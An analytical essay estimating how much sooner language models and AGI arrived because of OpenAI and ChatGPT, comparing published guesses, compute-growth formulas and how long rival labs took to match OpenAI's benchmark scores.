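The largest computer of 2026 is about 150 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4 four years earlier. It has about 19 times as many chips, and each chip is about eight times as fast. With the same number of chips, it would have been only about eight times as fast. Even that overestimates the gain if language models had come later, because Nvidia improved its chips so quickly partly to sell them to AI companies.

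The overhang would probably have been large enough to speed a late starter from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but nowhere near large enough to take it to the models of 2026. To get that far, it would first have had to persuade investors, order chips and build data centres, as the real companies did. OpenAI also did a lot to use up whatever safety advantage a small overhang offers. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* reports that the company secured up to $1.5 trillion of computing deals in 2025 alone.

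This also changes the compute-limited model, in which only the price of chips matters. A laboratory's compute depends on its budget too, and ChatGPT made budgets much larger. Even if AGI needs only a big enough computer, OpenAI could have brought it closer by getting somebody to pay for that computer earlier.

How much closer depends on when spending stops growing. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that the growth of training compute will become three to four times slower sometime between 2027 and 2029, so that an increase like the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Suppose spending reaches its limit in 2028 in the real history, and in 2032 in a history where everything started four years later. From 2032 on, laboratories in both histories could afford about the same computers. If AGI needs a computer that nobody can afford before 2035, it arrives at about the same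 time in both. But if it needs one that becomes affordable in 2027 in the real history, it arrives about four years later in the other. People who expect AGI very soon therefore have more reason to think OpenAI brought it forward.

### Preparation time

For people who worry about AI safety, the date of AGI matters mostly because of what they can do before then. A second reader in the discussion of Critch's essay argued that much of the safety research done before language models would have been of little use, because people had expected an AGI to work like a conventional program pursuing a goal, and language models turned out to be quite different. On this view, safety researchers could not have done much with any years they lost because of OpenAI.

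The first reader restated this as a point about preparation time, which runs from when researchers can make real technical progress on safety until AGI arrives. OpenAI may have brought both the start and the end of that period forward, and the earlier start could matter more. OpenAI made a similar claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, though it had an interest in believing this.

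The early start helps only if it lengthens the time between language models and AGI. The first reader doubted that it had, guessing that AGI follows language models after a fairly predictable period because language models are impressive and useful enough to drive AGI development. This guess matches the insight-limited row of the table, where the interval is 15 years with or without OpenAI.

OpenAI could even have shortened the interval between language models and AGI. Another reply pointed out that ChatGPT attracted a lot of money, mostly for making AI more capable rather than safer. Suppose that without this money and the competition it paid for, language models would have arrived in 2024 and AGI in 2042. The interval would have been 18 years instead of 15.

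These cases can be compared by giving a year of safety research without language models a value of q, where a year with them is worth 1. With the invented dates above, OpenAI's effect on useful research time is:

| World | Effect of OpenAI | If q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-limited | 4 − 4q years | Gains 3 years |
| Insight-limited | −4q years | Loses 1 year |
| Insight-limited, and competition shortens the interval | −3 − 4q years | Loses 4 years |

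In effect, the second reader thinks q is close to zero. That seems too low, because RLHF is older than the GPT models and still proved useful for them. But a lot of current safety research consists of testing language models or looking inside them, which nobody could have done in 2015.

The calculation also treats every year with language models as equally useful, which is doubtful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for hurrying partly on the grounds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so we should be willing to give up some time now to get more later. During takeoff, researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, and there may be many more researchers. If so, losing a year of takeoff to competition could outweigh gaining a year at the start.

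GPT-3 and ChatGPT probably had different effects on preparation time. Safety researchers could already study GPT-3 and its successors before ChatGPT came out, as one participant in the same discussion pointed out. ChatGPT did not change their research much and mainly brought public attention and investment. For preparation time alone, the best history might have been one where OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but nobody launched a popular chatbot for several more years. Defenders of ChatGPT's release reply that the public would not have become concerned without the excitement, and that since the excitement was bound to come at some point, it was better to have it early.

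Google kept its language models private, so if it had led the field, they might have existed for years before anyone outside the company could test their safety.

### What limited progress in practice?

If compute sets the pace, laboratories with similar computers should get similar results, and larger training runs should keep producing better models without much change in method. If ideas set the pace, larger runs should bring disappointing gains until somebody finds a new method, which should then improve abilities sharply without a matching increase in compute. If compute growth slows after 2028 as expected and AI keeps improving just as fast, that will be evidence for the insight-limited model.

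Events in 2025 mostly fit the insight-limited model. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) observed that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which had the largest known pretraining runs at the time, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By one estimate, reasoning training improved models about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have, though it made them cost much more to run. But GPT-4.5 was a clear improvement in some ways, and OpenAI had probably not given it very good reinforcement learning, so its results don't isolate the effect of size.

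Measurements of algorithmic progress are harder to interpret. They estimate how much less compute a laboratory needs each year to reach the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Meta's Llama models to estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of four to eight each year, which would make better methods about as important as bigger computers. However, one of its estimates ranges from no improvement to tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may have come from better training data rather than new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author claims no expertise, expresses doubt about the steady exponential trend and says the improvement in learning algorithms consists of the transformer plus perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018.

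In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with and without the main innovations of the past decade to find out which had mattered. They found that most innovations saved less than half the compute, but that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The older design it replaced needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 350-fold at the compute budgets of 2023. The transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. None of their networks had more than 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are a long extrapolation.

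Neither of those two ideas came from OpenAI, and the second corrected one of OpenAI's mistakes. But OpenAI may still have contributed in an insight-limited world by running large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers may not recognise its value until somebody pays for a large one. The transformer had been public for almost three years when OpenAI used GPT-3 to show how much a very large one could do.

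Their results also make it hard to separate the two models. They cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in chips, gives only about 1.4-fold a year, which would explain about a quarter of that growth, again on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer. If people had started spending later, they would have had less compute and taken longer to find out which ideas worked.

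A delay in language models would probably have delayed AGI too, though by somewhat less. Developers who started later could have made up some of the lost time by using known methods and existing chips, but the data centres and expensive experiments would still have had to wait for funding. The delay to AGI would be much smaller if AGI is decades away or needs an idea that has little to do with language models.

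## How much sooner did powerful AI arrive because of OpenAI?

Published estimates range from a week to seven years, and one researcher thinks OpenAI delayed AGI. Most of these estimates come from online discussions in 2023, where people gave a guess and a sentence or two of reasoning.

| Who | Year | What they removed | Which date moves | How far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader of Critch's essay | 2023 | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | First system like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years later | Few others could have made those bets, and fewer would have |
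| Another reader of the same essay | 2023 | ChatGPT's release | Chatbots from Google and others | About 6 months after ChatGPT | They were nearly ready |
| Sundar Pichai | 2025 | ChatGPT's release | Google's chatbot | "Maybe a few months" later | Google had a working version |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks later | ChatGPT added only a few percent to AI investment |
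| Oliver Habryka | 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks later | The extra money aimed more directly at AGI, and rivals began to race |
| Participants in an online discussion | 2023 | The whole AI safety community | AGI | Under 4 years to about 5 years later | The community helped to start the leading laboratories |
| François Chollet | 2024 | OpenAI | AGI | 5 to 10 years earlier | OpenAI ended open publishing and drew everyone into language models |

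Only Christiano and Habryka imagined the same event not happening and estimated how that would change when AGI arrives, so we can directly compare only their estimates. They are also the only ones who explained much of how they reached their numbers.

### How late would ChatGPT have been?

The reader who described the compute-limited and insight-limited worlds guessed that somebody would have built a system like ChatGPT three to seven years later if OpenAI had not scaled GPT-2 up to GPT-3 and had not invested in RLHF. They called this "not a very confident number" and asked other people for better ones.

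They chose ChatGPT as the milestone because they thought it was when the world noticed what AI could do. They expected a model as good as GPT-4 within three years of any company releasing something similar to ChatGPT, since building bigger language models would by then be an obvious step. They also counted the full three to seven years as time lost for safety research, which assumes that AGI would have been delayed by as much as ChatGPT.

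The upper end of this range looks too high. Seven years after ChatGPT is November 2029, almost ten years after Google trained Meena with about half as much compute as GPT-3. Google, Microsoft and Facebook would all have had to ignore large language models, or keep them private, for most of that decade. Three years is much more plausible. Google might have taken one to three years longer than OpenAI to train something like GPT-3, and its managers could then have held it back for another year or two.

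The second reader thought OpenAI had probably sped AI up overall, but guessed that Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. Pichai gave a similar answer in 2025. Both were imagining a world in which OpenAI had already published GPT-3, so their answers don't conflict with the estimate of three to seven years.

One guess does conflict with it. The reader who criticised Manheim's alternative history expected a delay of only six months to a year, even if DeepMind and Anthropic were missing too. To expect a shorter delay with more laboratories removed, that reader must think the technology depended much less on a few unusual laboratories.

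### Turning $10 billion into weeks

Christiano and Habryka started from Habryka's estimate that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra AI investment, or 2% to 5% of his total for 2023. Habryka thought most of it was inside Google and in the wider industry rather than in OpenAI. He also thought total investment could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT would then account for 8% to 20% of the variation that depended on products.

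Christiano converted the 2% to 5% increase in money into time. If progress is proportional to money, 2% more money for a year advances progress by about one week, and 5% more advances it by about two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed less than a week for an increase that lasted only one year, presumably because extra money can't immediately buy more good researchers. He guessed one to two weeks for a lasting increase, and one to four weeks for ChatGPT's release as a whole.

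A simple formula gives similar results for a lasting increase. Suppose AI investment grows g-fold each year, and ChatGPT permanently made it k times larger than it would otherwise have been. Without ChatGPT, investment would reach any given level later by

delay in years = ln k / ln g

If investment doubles every year, an increase of 2% to 5% equals 1.5 to 3.7 weeks of growth. If investment grows by only 30% a year, the same increase equals 4 to 10 weeks, because slower growth takes longer to make up the difference. Christiano said his answer depended on how fast investment was growing.

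Habryka thought a dollar invested because of ChatGPT did more to bring AGI closer than an average dollar of AI investment, much of which goes into ordinary applications. He guessed it did three to five times as much, but said he was very unsure. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies, and he expected the initial extra investment to attract more. He said his estimate wasn't enormously far from Christiano's.

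Some multiplier above one seems right, since Habryka's total of $200 billion to $500 billion must include a lot of spending unrelated to AGI. But the total is doubtful. Another participant pointed out that $50 billion a year at each of four big technology companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company, even if two-thirds of the money went to equipment, and those companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The participant guessed $50 billion for the major companies together, a smaller total that would make ChatGPT matter more. If that was nearly all the investment, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 20% of it, and the formula gives 14 weeks when investment doubles every year.

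OpenAI's effect is smaller if another company would soon have done the same thing. Christiano thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If Google had released a popular chatbot six months later, investors would have spent the same $10 billion half a year late. Losing 2% to 5% of investment for half a year delays progress by at most 1.3 weeks.

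Both men were writing within a few months of ChatGPT's release, and $10 billion now looks far too low. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $85 billion above its earlier growth trend. If ChatGPT caused even a quarter of that, it added more than $20 billion to one supplier's revenue in one year. An estimate of a few weeks can be right only if another chatbot would soon have set off the same boom.

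Habryka also thought ChatGPT's worst effect, apart from bringing AGI closer, might be to bring in more competitors, which these numbers don't measure. Google and Microsoft seemed to him much less careful than the leading labs at the time, and he expected regulation to be harder once both had committed to AI.

### The estimates for the AI safety community

In another 2023 discussion, people who worry about AI risk asked whether they had made it worse, since their community had played a part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One participant said these companies could have sped AI up because their explicit goal of building AGI made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training a general model, which other people would have called chasing science fiction. In this account, the companies then created demand for better chips and methods earlier than anyone else would have.

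One participant thought the community had brought AGI forward by about five years on average. Another had thought people believed it was 10 to 40 years. The person whose remark had started the discussion called an average of ten years "quite extreme" and gave only about a 3% chance that the community's actions had sped AI up by more than a decade. They argued that somebody would have tried the same things within ten years anyway because computing was getting so cheap.

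These estimates are for a world that also lacks DeepMind, Anthropic and years of writing about AI risk, so none of them measures the effect of OpenAI alone. That effect could even be larger than the estimates. One participant pointed out that Sutskever and Hassabis would still have been working on AI without any of these laboratories, and they might have worked on it together.

One participant in the discussion thought the community had brought forward the start of serious work on AGI much more than the arrival of AGI itself. Even if the community had given the world a ten-year head start, they expected that AGI would have come less than four years later without it, because people who started late would have had better chips and could have made the easy discoveries quickly.

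### How weeks and years fit together

Imagine somebody who believes that without OpenAI the first popular chatbot would have come four years later, and that if OpenAI had merely kept ChatGPT private, Google would have released one six months later. They also believe that AGI slips by 40% of any delay in chatbots. They would answer four different questions like this:

| What is removed | Delay to the first popular chatbot | Delay to AGI |
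|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 years | 19 months |
| ChatGPT's release | 6 months | 10 weeks |

These beliefs are invented but consistent, and they reproduce much of the spread in the published estimates. Four years is within the first reader's range, six months is the second reader's guess, and ten weeks is within Habryka's range. The longest of these is about 20 times the shortest. A factor of eight comes from removing the whole company rather than one product, and the remaining factor of two and a half comes from asking about chatbots rather than AGI.

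Habryka's estimate for OpenAI as a whole would also have been larger than his estimate for ChatGPT. He guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT did. If the earlier step also brought AGI forward by at least as much as the later one, the two together brought it forward by at least 16 to 32 weeks.

People still disagree about how much of a delay in chatbots carries over to AGI. The first reader implied that all of it does. If Google was six months behind, Christiano's figure of one to four weeks implies that only 4% to 15% does. Someone who thinks AGI has to wait for cheaper chips would say almost none.

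### Did OpenAI slow AI down?

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed OpenAI for ending the open publication of leading research, and for excitement about language models that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said that perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 and 2016, but that they made faster progress because they tried more ideas.

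Chollet's estimate depends on his view that language models are an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI. If he is right, most of the money that followed ChatGPT did nothing to bring AGI closer, though it did help if language models lead to AGI. So Chollet could agree with the first reader that OpenAI brought ChatGPT-like systems forward by years, and still disagree completely about how OpenAI affected the arrival of AGI.

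Chollet's main evidence was ARC, a set of puzzles he had designed to be easy for people but impossible to solve from memory. Language models did badly on them in June 2024. He accepted that if a model reached 80% within a year, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, although he wanted it to do so without training designed to anticipate the test. By July 2026, language models had scored about 98% on the original puzzles, in tests verified by the ARC Prize Foundation. Training on similar puzzles may explain some of the improvement, but the claim that language models were a dead end is now much harder to defend.

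Chollet's complaint about secrecy has held up better. Rivals who can't read about a method have to rediscover it, which must slow some of them down. But OpenAI kept o1's method secret too, and DeepSeek had a comparable model about four months later. Delays that short don't add up to five or ten years, and Chollet didn't say how he arrived at that number.

### What if the largest training runs had been smaller?

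Nobody in these discussions used measurements of the models themselves. The calculations in the rest of this section do, but they are new, rough checks, not published estimates.

The formula for investment also works for compute. Suppose the world's largest training run grows g-fold every year, and that without OpenAI it would have been k times smaller at every date. The field would then reach any given amount of compute ln k / ln g years later. With fivefold annual growth, a fivefold cut means a delay of one year, and a 25-fold cut means a delay of two.

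Fivefold annual growth in training compute is slightly faster than OpenAI managed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, a 68-fold increase in 34 months, or about 4.5-fold a year. The table also includes slower rates, such as the 1.4-fold a year that comes from better chips if nobody spends more.

| Largest run is smaller by a factor of | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
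|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 25 | 2 years | 2.9 years | 9.6 years |

Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months after GPT-4, gives a rough estimate of k. Epoch estimates that training Claude 2 took 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of GPT-4's total, but labels this figure speculative. If Claude 2 was typical of the largest models anyone else was training, removing GPT-4 would have caused a delay of about a year, or about 16 months counting from GPT-4's release.

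Nvidia's sales suggest a similar delay. Without the boom that almost quadrupled its data-centre revenue, if the largest training runs had been a quarter of the size, the delay would be about ten months, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year. The delay would be shorter if the boom had only come later, and allowing for higher chip prices would also lower the estimate.

The weakest assumption is that compute would have grown just as fast without OpenAI. Google's starting point in January 2020 was Meena, at about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, and GPT-4 used about 130 times as much. The date at which Google would have reached GPT-4's compute depends almost entirely on how quickly it raised its spending:

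- At fivefold growth a year, it gets there in early 2023, about when OpenAI released GPT-4.
- At threefold growth, it gets there in mid-2024, about 15 months late.
- If compute only doubles each year, it gets there at the start of 2027, almost four years late.

Threefold growth seems more plausible than fivefold, since GPT-3 and ChatGPT prompted much of the rush to spend. But even with more compute than GPT-4 used, Google might have trained translation models instead of a general language model. Better methods, on the other hand, could have brought the date forward by letting Google match GPT-4's ability with less compute.

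### How soon did rivals match OpenAI's records?

We can also look at how far other companies trailed OpenAI. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model. In Epoch AI's analysis of data up to June 2026, GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. The next-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. Since GPT-4, the typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

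The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reads the chart partly as a record of how long rivals needed to match GPT-4. For later models that reading doesn't quite work, because OpenAI often broke its own records. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, for example. To see what the field would have had without OpenAI's models, we need the date on which another company first reached each score. Epoch's scores give these lags:

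| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First rival to reach it | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 352 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 98 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 84 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 103 days |
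| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 84 days |

Each lag separately measures how far the rest of the field was behind at the time, so the lags don't add up to a longer delay. The gap was about a year in 2023 and usually two to four months after that. In June 2026 the best score was 161.3, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Without OpenAI's models, it would have been 161.0, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

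The scores are uncertain, and Epoch counts even a tiny increase as a change of leader. GPT-4's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 133, so its lead might have been noticeably shorter or longer than 352 days. The index also uses release dates, and companies often finish a model long before they release it. OpenAI was already demonstrating GPT-4 in August 2022, and Google kept PaLM private when it was probably the most capable language model in the world.

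Removing OpenAI's models from the list exaggerates the delay, because it also removes the work of OpenAI's researchers, many of whom would otherwise have been at Google. But overall, the lags probably understate the delay, because every company in the table was reacting to OpenAI.

Google was the only rival in the table that existed before OpenAI. People from OpenAI founded Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, and DeepSeek started after ChatGPT. If only Google's models count, the first to reach GPT-4's score was the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 427 days after GPT-4's release. The lag behind o1-mini grows from 130 days to 194, and no Google model that Epoch had scored by June 2026 matched GPT-5.4 Pro.

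Google was also hurrying to catch up with OpenAI, and could learn from OpenAI's results. The speed with which it matched o1 suggests how much that helped. Before o1, the best score by a rival was 134.3, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached in October 2024. The top scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, a rival would have reached o1's score in the middle of May 2025, five months after o1, but Google took only a little over three months. The 15-point pace also includes records set by OpenAI, so rivals who had never seen o1 would probably have taken longer than five months.

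GPT-4's lag is the most informative of the seven, because the other companies had only just begun to spend heavily when it came out. They took a year to match it, even though they had already seen GPT-3 and ChatGPT and investors were eager to fund the attempt. Without those examples and that funding, they would almost certainly have needed longer.
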